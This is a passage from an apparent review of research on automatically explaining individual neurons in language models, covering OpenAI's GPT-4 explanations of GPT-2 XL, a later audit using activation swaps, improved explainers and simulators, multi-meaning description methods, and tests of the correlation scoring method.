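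OpenAI's researchers do not appear to have published a reply to the audit, but others accepted its main finding. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, cite the audit for the statement that automatic descriptions are "often low-precision", and thank Saunders and Steven Bills for comments on a draft. They described every neuron in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and concluded from early use of the descriptions that researchers needed a score that measures precision. Their own score still used 20 top excerpts and five random ones, so its random text was no more likely than OpenAI's to reveal a rare false prediction. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a 2025 workshop paper, later proposed simple sanity checks for such scores.

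### Swapping activations between sentences

A neuron can respond to a concept without the model using that neuron for anything related to the concept. To test whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons as their explanations suggest, Huang and colleagues ran interchange interventions, which replace a neuron's activation on one text with its activation on another.

Take a neuron that GPT-4 has explained as responding to years, and the prompt "The year after 2023 is". The model should continue with "2024". The test then goes as follows:

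1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to the recorded value and leave everything else alone.
3. Look at the answer.

If the neuron carries the year that the model uses for this task, the answer should change to "2001". If the answer is still "2024", either the neuron does not carry that information or other parts of the model carry it too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of prompt pairs in which the answer changes as predicted. Computing OpenAI's ablation score also involves changing activations inside the model, but that score measures whether an explanation preserves the neuron's effect, whatever that effect is.

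The audit used six broad concepts, with two tasks for each. Together, they covered 27 percent of OpenAI's explanations, or more than 80,000 neurons.

| Concept | Share of explanations | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Converting miles to kilometres; comparing two years |
| Verbs | 9% | Choosing a tense; telling whether a verb takes an object |
| Locations | 4% | Naming a country's capital; naming a landmark's city |
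| Names of people | 1% | Choosing "he" or "she"; naming a person's office |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choosing a tense; naming the next day |
| Plurals | 0.1% | Matching a verb to its subject; matching a pronoun to its noun |

For each task, Huang and colleagues inserted at least 30 words or phrases, one at a time, into a sentence template, made sure that GPT-2 XL gave the right answer for all of them, and paired the sentences at random to get 256 pairs. In layers 1 to 24, they swapped activations at the inserted word, such as "Canada" in "The capital of Canada is". In later layers, they swapped them at the last token of the prompt.

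They swapped groups of neurons as well as single ones, and ranked the neurons in three ways to choose the groups. The first ranking used GPT-4's explanations and their scores. The second used token correlation, which favours neurons that are active on the relevant words in the test sentences and inactive on the other words. The third was random. For each ranking, they swapped the top 1 percent, 6 percent, 12 percent and so on, up to all the neurons.

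Groups of neurons chosen by token correlation had by far the largest effect. Groups chosen by explanation did about as well as random groups on most tasks, except for numbers, where they did better than random groups but much worse than those chosen by token correlation. According to Huang and colleagues, someone using GPT-4's explanations to decide which weights to change when editing the model's knowledge would do about as well by choosing neurons at random.

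Swapping all the neurons together affected every task, with the largest effect in the first layer. There, the 1,280 neurons with the highest token correlation, a fifth of the layer, accounted for 80 percent of the effect. In the middle and later layers, swaps worked only when they covered several consecutive layers. The researchers found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

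### What the failed swaps prove

The comparison with token correlation is uneven because the correlation ranking used the neurons' activations on the test sentences themselves, whereas GPT-4 had seen five excerpts of ordinary web text. The comparison shows that researchers can find neurons with an effect, but not that GPT-4 could have found them from the information it had.

For the rarer concepts, GPT-4 also had too few relevant explanations to rank. Only 0.1 percent of the explanations mention plurals and 0.3 percent mention time, so even the top 1 percent must consist mostly of neurons with explanations about something else, unless the relevant ones are concentrated in a few layers. This shortage cannot explain the poor results on verbs, which 9 percent of the explanations mention. But only 0.55 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored 0.8 or higher on any subject, so the groups must have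 included many neurons with lower-scoring explanations. The swaps are therefore weaker evidence about the best explanations than the precision and recall figures are.

A swap also tests for something different from what the explanations describe. Both sentences in a pair contained an example of the concept. A neuron that responded equally strongly to every country would fit the explanation "countries" perfectly, yet swapping its activation on "Canada" for its activation on "France" would change nothing, because the two values are the same. The answer can change only if the neurons carry information about which country it is. A group of neurons with narrower explanations might do so, but for a single neuron this is a much stronger requirement than fitting its explanation.

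Bills and colleagues had said that their explanations did not cover a neuron's downstream effects, so the audit's causal results don't contradict OpenAI's claims. But they are a reason not to assume that a neuron that responds to numbers also does the arithmetic. Twelve tasks are not many for a model with 307,200 neurons, and Huang and colleagues accept that a neuron could matter for some task they had not tried. They argue that each failure should still reduce confidence in an explanation, and that a single success would be strong evidence for it.

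### Is English the right language for explanations?

More than 30 percent of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to", which Huang and colleagues point out is ambiguous. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could mean Italian food in general, pizza toppings, or both. "Words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'" might refer to words that begin with "an", or to all English prefixes that negate a word, such as "un" and "in".

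The word "specifically" is also ambiguous. The explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't make clear whether the neuron should be active on a question mark. Even "between 2000 and 2003" leaves it unclear whether the two end years count, and the researchers had to decide that they did. Readers can't ask for clarification because the 307,200 explanations are stored text.

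This vagueness affects the audit too. If an auditor takes "specifically periods" to include question marks and the neuron ignores them, precision falls. Recall falls if the auditor counts only periods but the neuron also responds to question marks. OpenAI's simulator was not limited to yes or no, because it could predict 8 for a period and 3 for a question mark. Some phrases that look sloppy in a yes-or-no test may reasonably describe strong and weak activity.

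One remedy would be to limit explainers to a small, carefully defined part of English. But readers would need training to understand it, and Huang and colleagues argue that researchers might as well use an existing formal language, such as a programming language.

Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a new description language instead. Each part of a description matches an exact string, any form of a word, or any member of a category, and users can combine parts or restrict them to a context. "A day of the week after the word 'on'" would need two parts. They tested the language on directions from sparse autoencoders in GPT-2 small and the newer Gemma-2-2B. The descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 for English ones written with a version of OpenAI's prompt and 139 for another English method. Directions that behaved alike also got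 more consistent descriptions.

Overall, the explanations in the formal language were only about as accurate as the English ones. Vague wording was evidently not what limited accuracy there, and it may not be the main problem for neurons either. A formal language also doesn't remove all the vagueness. With "any member of the category 'colour'", for example, someone still has to decide whether "salmon" counts.

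Atkinson and Feucht think the hard parts of interpretability are mainly conceptual, because researchers don't know what form an interpretation should take or which units to interpret.

### Are single neurons the right unit?

Huang and colleagues concluded that single neurons are not the best units for understanding what causes a model's behaviour, citing the failed single-neuron swaps and the many unrelated activations. They were more hopeful about explaining how groups of neurons work together, and also suggested looking at attention and the running state passed between layers.

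Later work supports the idea of groups, but the groups can be much smaller than the audit suggested. Zhengxuan Wu, who co-wrote the audit, returned to the question in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The team chose neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by estimating each one's effect on the output instead of by reading explanations or comparing activations. About 200 neurons, counted once for each position in the sentence where they were used, were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does". The model has 458,752 MLP neurons. Neurons did as well in this test as directions from sparse autoencoders.

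A neuron can also belong to such a group without having a visible effect of its own. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. They switched off nearly all the other neurons in the same six layers, then removed members of the group and measured the change in the model's predictions as a KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place and 4.56 with all six removed. Removing any one of them raised it to no more than 0.07, because the remaining neurons made up for the loss.

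A test that changes one neuron at a time would have missed all six. In another group, which copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one particular neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

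## 2023 to 2026: better explainers and neurons with several meanings

The 2023 audit pointed to explanations that left out details and neurons that also responded to unrelated things. Later researchers worked on both problems. Some tried to write one better short description for each neuron, while others gave each neuron several descriptions.

### Simpler prompts for the same neurons

OpenAI's prompt put each token on its own line with its activation, although most activations were zero. In October 2023, Lee and colleagues, a team from UC San Diego and two high schools, kept OpenAI's code and worked examples but tried four simpler prompt layouts on GPT-2 XL's neurons. "Summary" gives the plain text of each excerpt, followed by a list of its most active tokens. "Highlight" instead marks those tokens in the text with square brackets. "Highlight Summary" does both, and the fourth layout also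 gives the activations of the marked tokens.

| Prompt | Tokens | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Highlight Summary | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| With activations | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

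The scores are averages over randomly chosen neurons. The co-authors gave the ratings, from 1 to 5, in a blind comparison that used only neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data.

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, all four layouts beat the original. The Summary layout raised the average score by 30 percent, and raters chose its explanation as the best of five in about a third of cases, compared with 14 percent for the original. Giving GPT-3.5 more information than Summary provides did not help. Lee and colleagues suggest that explainers struggle with too much complexity.

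With GPT-4, none of the overall differences between prompts was statistically significant. Some of the explanations were too similar for any prompt to be rated much better than the others. For a neuron in the first layer, for example, the five explanations the raters saw included "words related to retail and stores" and "words related to retail and products".

The third evaluation compared GPT-3.5's explanations of 3,880 neurons with the ones OpenAI had published, using the same measure of similarity in meaning as for the neuron puzzles. Summary's explanations were closer to OpenAI's than those from the original prompt, at 0.847 against 0.817 for random neurons and 0.903 against 0.882 for the thousand highest-scoring ones. This comparison cost only two cents per thousand neurons, but an explanation can score well by matching GPT-4's even when GPT-4 was wrong. Most of the published explanations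 for random neurons had scored poorly, so agreement with them is weak evidence of quality.

Summary also needs less than half as many tokens. Lee and colleagues spent about $200 per thousand neurons on GPT-4 explanations from all five prompts. If the cost is proportional to prompt length, explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $22,000 with the original prompt and $9,000 with Summary. These estimates exclude scoring. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, simulation and scoring cost 32 times as much as writing the explanations, so a shorter prompt saved very little overall.

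With the Summary prompt, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 on neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, averaging 0.293 against 0.225. The raters did not think GPT-3.5's explanations were better. The simulator was also a version of GPT-3.5, and it may work better with explanations from a closely related model. If so, a score depends partly on which explainer and simulator are paired.

The GPT-4 results matter most for OpenAI's data because GPT-4 wrote the published explanations. GPT-4's average score hardly changed across five layouts, so the layout did not cause its low scores.

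### A trained explainer and a trained simulator

An explainer's first answer is often not its best. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, used one explainer to sample five descriptions of a neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One description, about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. The other four, including one about stability and reliability, scored between 0.01 and 0.28. A researcher who saw only one of those four might have concluded that the neuron had no clear meaning.

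In October 2024, the team described all 458,752 MLP neurons in that model by writing many descriptions of each and keeping the best, a method called best-of-k selection:

1. They collected the excerpts that activated each neuron most from a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. They split the text into three equal parts, for writing descriptions, choosing among them and testing the winners.
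2. They sampled k descriptions, each time showing the explainer a different selection of 10 to 20 excerpts with the active tokens marked.
3. They scored every description on excerpts that the explainer had not seen, and kept the one with the highest score.
4. They trained an explainer on the winning descriptions, so that it would need fewer attempts.

The explainer was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The team trained it on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. After training, 50 attempts gave about the same result as 150 had before. Each extra attempt added less than the one before. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores. The team thinks this happened because the descriptions became less varied, and picking the best of several descriptions helps only if they differ.

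For the full database, they used the best of 25 candidate descriptions. Scoring so many candidates with a large prompted simulator would have been too slow, so they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict the activations directly from a description and a text.

The team spent $15,951 on writing descriptions and $5,174 on scoring them, or about $0.046 per neuron. That paid for two sets of 25 candidates, because each neuron in this model needs two descriptions. Its activation is a product,

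a = SiLU(w₁ · x) × (w₂ · x)

where SiLU is a curve much like GELU, and w₁ and w₂ are two separate sets of input weights. The second factor can be negative, so the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. One neuron is most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and most positive on phrases such as "east coast" and "Eastern Sierra". A single description of its positive end would miss half of what it does.

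Bills and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. Transluce's automatic descriptions did slightly better than a person's. Four experts tried the task, and the one with the highest scores described 100 randomly chosen neurons, spending about 3.6 minutes on each. This annotator could revise a description after seeing the simulator's score, and wrote three per neuron on average. On new excerpts, the best human descriptions had an average score of 0.55, and the best automatic ones 0.61. The automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

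The team then scored the same descriptions with a larger Llama model, which it had prompted using OpenAI's method but not trained for the task. Changing only the simulator cut both averages by almost 40 percent, to 0.34 for the human descriptions and 0.38 for the automatic ones. The equal drops suggest that the trained simulator did not favour automatic descriptions by much, even though it had learned from them. Choi and colleagues still warn that training could teach a simulator patterns that a human reader would not get from a description.

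The scores of 0.15 in 2023 and 0.61 in 2024 can't be compared directly to measure how much descriptions improved. Besides using a trained simulator, Transluce studied a different subject model, described the positive and negative ends of each neuron separately, and chose the best of 25 attempts. Four fifths of its scoring excerpts were top-activating, compared with half of OpenAI's. Choi and colleagues also tried OpenAI's original layout of one token and activation per line. It did worse than their own layout but still averaged more than OpenAI's 0.151, so better prompts don't explain the whole gap.

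In GPT-2 XL, scores fell from the early layers to the later ones, but in Llama they fell only until layer 11 and then rose. The most common scores were near 0 in most layers of GPT-2 XL, but around 0.5 or above in Llama. Later layers are therefore not harder to explain in every model, or at least not under every scoring method.

Researchers would have to run one method on both models to find out how much of the gap is due to the neurons. They could use the explainer and simulator that Transluce has published, each with 8 billion parameters, but the simulator was trained only on Llama's neurons and might do less well on GPT-2 XL's.

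### How several meanings lower a score

Even a perfect simulator cannot get a high score from an explanation that covers only some of a neuron's activity. A simplified example shows how large this effect can be. Take a neuron that responds equally strongly to k unrelated sets of tokens, each making up a small share p of the text. The explanation names one set, and the simulator predicts full activity on that set and none elsewhere. The correlation is then

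r = p(1 − kp) / √[kp(1 − kp) × p(1 − p)] = √[(1 − kp) / (k(1 − p))] ≈ 1/√k

because kp and p are both small.

| Meanings (k) | Highest score when the explanation names one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.32 |
| 44 | 0.15 |

An average neuron in GPT-2 XL scores about 0.15. Suppose a neuron has k equally strong and equally common meanings, and GPT-4 describes one of them. If the simulated activations have a correlation of q with the activity from that meaning and none with the rest, the score is about q/√k. If GPT-4's description were perfect (q = 1), the neuron would need about 44 meanings to score 0.15, so a mixture of causes is more likely. A neuron with one meaning and a q of 0.15 gets the same score as a neuron with five meanings and a q of 0.34, so we cannot infer the number of meanings from the score.

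A neuron's meanings are also unlikely to be equally strong. Suppose a neuron has ten equally common meanings, one with an activation of 10 and nine with an activation of 3. Explaining only the strongest meaning accounts for 100/(100 + 9 × 9), or 55 percent, of the variation and scores about 0.74. That is slightly higher than the score for explaining one meaning of a neuron with two equal meanings.

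All these numbers apply to text in which each meaning appears at its usual frequency. Top-and-random scoring can hide a neuron's other meanings.

### Five descriptions for each GPT-2 XL neuron

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf et al., 2025) describes each of a neuron's meanings separately. Kopf and colleagues tried this on 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL, 20 each from layers 0, 20 and 40, and compared the results with OpenAI's explanations of the same neurons.

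For each neuron, Kopf and colleagues took 1,000 web excerpts of up to 512 tokens from the one percent with the highest average activation. They used a standard clustering method to sort the excerpts into five groups by meaning. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, 20 excerpts from each group, with the most active tokens marked, and had it describe what the excerpts had in common. Every neuron therefore got five descriptions, however many meanings it had. If the five were similar, the researchers took this as a sign that the neuron had one meaning.

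The researchers tested the descriptions without a simulator. They had Gemini write ten texts to fit each description, then compared the neuron's average activation on these texts with its average on 1,000 unrelated ones. Their main measure, the AUC, is the chance that a text written to fit the description activates the neuron more than an unrelated text does. A useless description scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

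| Descriptions | Average of five | Best of five |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| PRISM descriptions of other neurons | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Descriptions of random groups of sentences | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| OpenAI (one per neuron) | 0.64 | – |

It is unfair to compare the 0.85 that Kopf and colleagues emphasise with OpenAI's 0.64, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single one. Even descriptions of the wrong neurons reach 0.65 when researchers keep the best of five. On average, PRISM's descriptions were no better than OpenAI's. But its 0.85 is higher than the random controls' 0.65 to 0.68, which is evidence that PRISM finds at least one good description for many neurons. To show that its clusters are responsible, someone would also have to let GPT-4 write five explanations per neuron using OpenAI's method and keep the best. Transluce's results suggest that this would raise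 OpenAI's score a great deal.

The averages are also weak evidence that each neuron has five meanings. If the neuron responded to what all five descriptions name, the average score should be much closer to the best score. Some of PRISM's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons hardly name a concept. One begins "Rope access, locations in Arkansas, educational courses, probation terms, Nigerian aid". Gemini evidently found nothing in common among the excerpts in that group and listed their subjects.

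The test favours neurons that stay active throughout a text. If a neuron reaches 10 on a single "don't stop" in 512 tokens, that peak adds only 0.02 to its average activation, and small changes elsewhere in the text can easily hide it. OpenAI ranked excerpts by their most active token, so its explanations often describe brief peaks that PRISM's averages would miss.

PRISM's main example is neuron 3815 in layer 47, which OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. Layer 47 is the last layer in GPT-2 XL, so the neuron's output can affect only the prediction of the next token. The passages behind these seemingly unrelated descriptions could share a likely next token, like those that activate the "from" neuron. Clustering texts by subject would not reveal this.

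Kopf and colleagues also made descriptions from excerpts that activated the neuron less. The best of five descriptions had an AUC of 0.85 whether they used the top quarter of excerpts or the top one percent, but only 0.69 with the bottom quarter, about as low as the random controls. The low score is partly due to the test itself. Unrelated text usually activates a neuron more than text on which it is barely active, so even an accurate description of the barely activating text will get a low AUC.

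PRISM would be hard to apply to a whole model because it took about nine minutes per neuron on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, covering every neuron in GPT-2 XL would take more than five years.

### Counting meanings

*NeuronScope* (January 2026) tries to find how many meanings a neuron has instead of fixing the number in advance. GPT-4o writes several broad explanations of the neuron from its top excerpts and splits them into single conditions, such as "the '#' symbol in Python comments". A clustering method then groups similar conditions, and each group counts as one meaning. GPT-4o revises each group's description for up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round based on how well earlier versions predicted the neuron's activations.

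The experiments covered four layers in each of three models. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 meanings, depending on the layer, while those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B averaged between 2.2 and 2.5. The researchers chose the 200 neurons that were active most often in each layer, which are not typical. A neuron that is active on a large share of text probably has more meanings, or a broader meaning, than one that is rarely active.

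The method also counts groups of phrases in GPT-4o's explanations rather than groups of texts, so it can count one meaning more than once. For a neuron in layer 5 of Llama, the final list has one description for the token "Rolla", a city in Missouri, another for towns known for an institution or event, and a third for any town or city in the world, which includes the other two. Transluce's method had given this neuron a single description, the names of certain US cities, often near a mention of a university. Another neuron has six descriptions, all about computer code. For both neurons, the descriptions are much more closely related than those of a neuron that responds to both Korean text and academic citations.

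Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. In layer 5 of Llama, the average rose from 0.45 to 0.51. These gains compare the method only with itself before rewriting, so they do not show how much several descriptions improve on one. Part of the gain may come from choosing among up to 40 candidates by their scores. When Choi and colleagues chose the best of 25 descriptions on one set of excerpts and tested them on another, the average score fell by 0.04.

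The scores cannot be compared with OpenAI's either. The formula in *NeuronScope* scores each description's predicted activations only on the texts that belong to that description's meaning, so the neuron's other meanings cannot lower the score the way they could in OpenAI's test.

### Whether the strength of an activation tells meanings apart

A neuron with several meanings would be easier to use if each meaning had its own activation range, such as 2 to 4 for sport and 6 to 8 for business. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) report a pattern like this in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They study the individual numbers in the hidden state that a layer passes on, rather than MLP neurons. Their concepts are category labels from text datasets, such as world news, sport, business and technology.

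Haider and colleagues recorded each unit's values separately for each label. The values for one label formed roughly a bell curve, and for the units that responded most strongly to a label, the curves for different labels had different averages and limited overlap. The researchers then assigned each label the range

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

where μ is the unit's average on texts with that label and σ is the standard deviation. On a bell curve, this range includes almost 99 percent of the values.

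To test the ranges, they tried to stop a model from recognising one label without affecting its recognition of the others. They set many units to zero, either always or only when a unit's value was within the label's range. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and texts | Method | Drop on the chosen label | Drop on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | Always zero | 87 | 16 |
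| GPT-2, news | Zero within the range | 85 | 6 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | Always zero | 99 | 91 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | Zero within the range | 99 | 66 |

The ranges clearly help, but a drop of 66 points on the other labels is very large and suggests that the ranges in Llama overlap a great deal. For example, if the values for two labels form bell curves of equal width with averages two standard deviations apart, the range for one label includes about 69 percent of the values for the other. The averages would have to be almost five standard deviations apart for that share to fall below one percent.

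GPT-2 and BERT had an advantage because the researchers had trained both to sort these same texts. The researchers also applied the test at the second-to-last layer, where this training is likely to have separated texts with different labels. Llama had no such training, so its results are a better guide to ordinary language models.

The finding also does not carry over directly to the neurons that OpenAI explained. A number in the running state is a sum of contributions from many neurons and attention steps, and such sums often form a bell curve. A GELU neuron's activations do not form a bell curve, because they have a minimum just below zero and most lie close to it.

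A group led by Michael Pichat used OpenAI's released data to study neurons in the first two MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues, 2025) summarises this series of studies. For each neuron, the group took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation and compared their embeddings to measure how similar any two tokens were.

In November 2024, Pichat and colleagues reported that a neuron's tokens became more alike as activations rose, which they called "categorical convergence". Among tokens with moderately strong activations, those next to each other in the activation ranking were often unrelated. When the researchers grouped a neuron's tokens by meaning, the groups' activation levels overlapped, and only the most strongly activating tokens stood out to some extent.

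Pichat and colleagues looked only at the first two of 48 layers, which would explain why their result seems to contradict that of Haider and colleagues. Haider and colleagues also found heavy overlap in early layers, with separate curves appearing only from about the fifth or sixth layer.

They explain the convergence by how a neuron adds up its inputs. Suppose a neuron receives input from three earlier ones, and each can add 3 to its sum. A token that activates only one of them brings the sum to 3, and three tokens that each activate a different one may have nothing in common. A token that activates all three brings the sum to 9. Such tokens must each fit all three earlier neurons, so they are likely to resemble one another. The tokens that activate a neuron most strongly would then be the most alike.

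If this is right, OpenAI's method showed GPT-4 the excerpts that made each neuron easiest to describe. An explanation based on these top excerpts could be accurate for them and still fail at moderate activations, where the tokens are more mixed. This fits the audit's finding that high-scoring explanations missed half of the strings that activated their neurons.

The evidence for this is limited. The first two layers contain about 4 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons, and 100 tokens are about 0.2 percent of its vocabulary. Averaging by token also removes the context. The "hypothetical had" neuron would show only a moderate average on "had", next to tokens that may be unrelated. Pichat and colleagues also rely on the connections between neurons in successive layers, which leave out the attention step in between.

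### Neurons or directions

Describing neurons better is worthwhile only if neurons are reasonable units to describe. EleutherAI reported in 2024 that directions from sparse autoencoders are much easier to interpret than neurons. This held even when EleutherAI made the neurons sparse too, by keeping only the most active ones and setting the rest to zero, so sparsity alone does not explain the difference.

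With PRISM, by contrast, the best descriptions reached an AUC of 0.85 for neurons in GPT-2 XL and 0.71 for neurons in Llama, but only 0.57 and 0.54 for two sets of sparse autoencoder directions. Kopf and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that sparse autoencoders make models easier to interpret. However, their measure seems to put sparse units at a disadvantage, because a sparse direction will often be at zero on both texts in a comparison, and the formula they give counts such a tie as a failure. They also measured the gap, in standard deviations, between a unit's average activation on the two kinds of text. The directions scored higher on this measure, at 6.0 and 5.3 against 3.0 and 1.2 for the neurons. The results varied so much from unit to unit that these averages are weak evidence either way.

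The strongest case for neurons comes from Arora and colleagues' work on verb forms, in which a small set of neurons did as well as sparse autoencoder directions. This is compatible with EleutherAI's result because the tests differ. EleutherAI tested whether a description predicts a unit's activity on varied text, where all its meanings can come up, while Arora and colleagues tested how few units are enough to reproduce one behaviour on one type of sentence. A neuron that responds to plural nouns, Korean text and three other things is hard to describe in general, and an explanation that mentions only plural nouns might score 0.45 at best. But in sentences about athletes and managers, the other four meanings never come up, so the neuron can be just as useful for tracing the behaviour as a direction that responds only to plural nouns.

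The neurons in a small group may also be hard to describe. Arora and colleagues did not need a description of any neuron in theirs. Using directions that are easy to describe does not guarantee a smaller group, either. Haider and colleagues mention duplicate and missing features among the known problems of sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder splits one feature into three near-copies, each copy may be easy to describe, but tracing a behaviour that depends on the feature will take three units instead of one.

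Sparse autoencoders also need training before use, while neurons are already part of the model. This was one reason Choi and colleagues described neurons, and they found the descriptions useful for tracing some of Llama's mistakes. They also found neurons with descriptions about the Bible that were active on unrelated text. That mismatch is an error in a general list of what each neuron means, but it may help someone investigate why the model made a mistake on that text, because the model could be mixing up two things that share a neuron.

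## 2025 and 2026: tests of the scoring method

Researchers usually judge descriptions of neurons or directions by a score, and *NeuronScope* still used OpenAI's correlation score in January 2026. Several groups have since tested the scores themselves. In a paper dated 1 December 2026, Chen took 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release and examined how high a rule that didn't use the explanation could score on the same excerpts.

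Such a rule can use facts about how OpenAI built the test, such as a token's position or which excerpt it belongs to, but not the explanation or the text. If the rule scores as high as the simulator, the simulator's score alone is not evidence that the explanation describes the neuron. Chen also requires the simulator's advantage over these rules to disappear when explanations are shuffled among neurons. Zhang and Wang similarly require explanations to beat an uninformative baseline.

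### Credit within and between excerpts

OpenAI calculated one correlation over all the tokens of a neuron's ten excerpts. A simulator can therefore earn credit by predicting which excerpts activate the neuron more overall, by predicting which tokens within an excerpt do, or both. To separate the two, Chen splits each true activation's distance from the overall average into two parts:

a − ā = (a − āₑ) + (āₑ − ā)

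where āₑ is the average over the token's own excerpt. The simulated activations split in the same way. When we multiply the true and simulated distances and add up the products, the mixed terms cancel, because the distances from an excerpt's own average add up to zero within that excerpt. Dividing the rest by the usual denominator gives

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation between true and simulated activations after subtracting each excerpt's average, and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' true and simulated averages. The term η² is the share of the variation in the true activations that comes from differences between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the simulated activations.

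For example, suppose a neuron responds to "stop" after "not", and the test has two excerpts of four tokens each. The simulator also predicts activity on "not".

| | please | do | not | stop | the | bus | was | late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both the true and the simulated activations average 2 in the first excerpt and 0 in the second. The denominator is √(56 × 24), or about 36.7. Differences within excerpts add 16 to the numerator and differences between them add 8, so

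r = 16/36.7 + 8/36.7 ≈ 0.436 + 0.218 ≈ 0.655

A third of the score comes from predicting that the first excerpt is more active than the second. A simulator that predicted 2 for every token in the first excerpt and 0 for every token in the second would score 0.378 without showing which word matters.

That number, η, is the highest possible score for predictions that are the same for every token in an excerpt. It depends on how many tokens the neuron is active on. For example, a neuron might be scored on five top excerpts of 64 tokens and five random ones in which it is inactive. If it is fully active on one token in each top excerpt, η is 0.09. It rises to 0.29 with ten active tokens and to 1 with all 64.

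### Results for 400 neurons

| Prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
| True average of each excerpt | 0.288 |
| 1 on the five excerpts listed first, 0 on the rest | 0.227 |
| Jev (a 2026 model) with GPT-4's explanation | 0.197 |
| GPT-4 with its own explanation | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GPT-4's explanation | 0.125 |
| Jev with a shuffled explanation | 0.017 |
| 1 on the middle token of each excerpt, 0 on the rest | 0.004 |

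The average η over the 400 neurons is 0.288. This is a ceiling and can't be compared fairly with a simulator's score, because η uses the true activations that a simulator has to predict.

The rule that scores 0.227 needs only the order of the excerpts in OpenAI's files, which list the five top-activating ones first. It beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. On neuron 5861 in layer 12, where the gap is about typical, the rule scores 0.147 and GPT-4 scores 0.036. Chen came up with the rule after seeing the data. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so it could not have used the rule. The result shows how much of the score can be obtained by knowing which excerpts are the top ones.

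This credit can also be legitimate, because if a neuron responds to passages about television, a good explanation should help the simulator tell those passages from others. But a score of 0.16, or even 0.28, does not by itself show that an explanation helps predict activity from token to token.

In the two parts of the formula, GPT-4's r_w averaged 0.143 and its r_b averaged 0.270. Multiplying averages is imprecise, but it suggests that most of GPT-4's 0.160 came from within excerpts. GPT-4 was surprisingly bad at telling the excerpts apart, given that half of them were among those that activated the neuron most. An explanation that captured what those top excerpts had in common should have done better.

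High scores are less ambiguous, because differences between excerpts can contribute no more than η. If a neuron with an η of 0.29 scores 0.8, at least 0.51 must come from differences within excerpts. Only a neuron that stays active through much of its top excerpts could score 0.8 without the simulator predicting activations on individual tokens.

### Newer simulators with the same explanations

Jev is a commercial model that TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026. It assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of generating text. Chen asked it about each token separately, with ten answers that ranged from "nothing to do with the description" to the strongest possible instance, and used the expected value as the prediction.

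With GPT-4's explanations, Jev scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons. With shuffled explanations, its average score fell to 0.017, and the real explanation scored higher than the shuffled one on 334 neurons. This is good evidence that GPT-4's explanations contain information about their neurons, because the simulator and the excerpts stayed the same. There is no such comparison with GPT-4 as the simulator, because OpenAI's files contain only its predictions from each neuron's own explanation.

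TypeSafe AI has not disclosed Jev's training data, which could include OpenAI's release. Chen therefore also tested Jev on newly recorded activations of 49 sparse autoencoder directions in GPT-2 small. It scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from within excerpts, so Jev can use an explanation to predict individual tokens.

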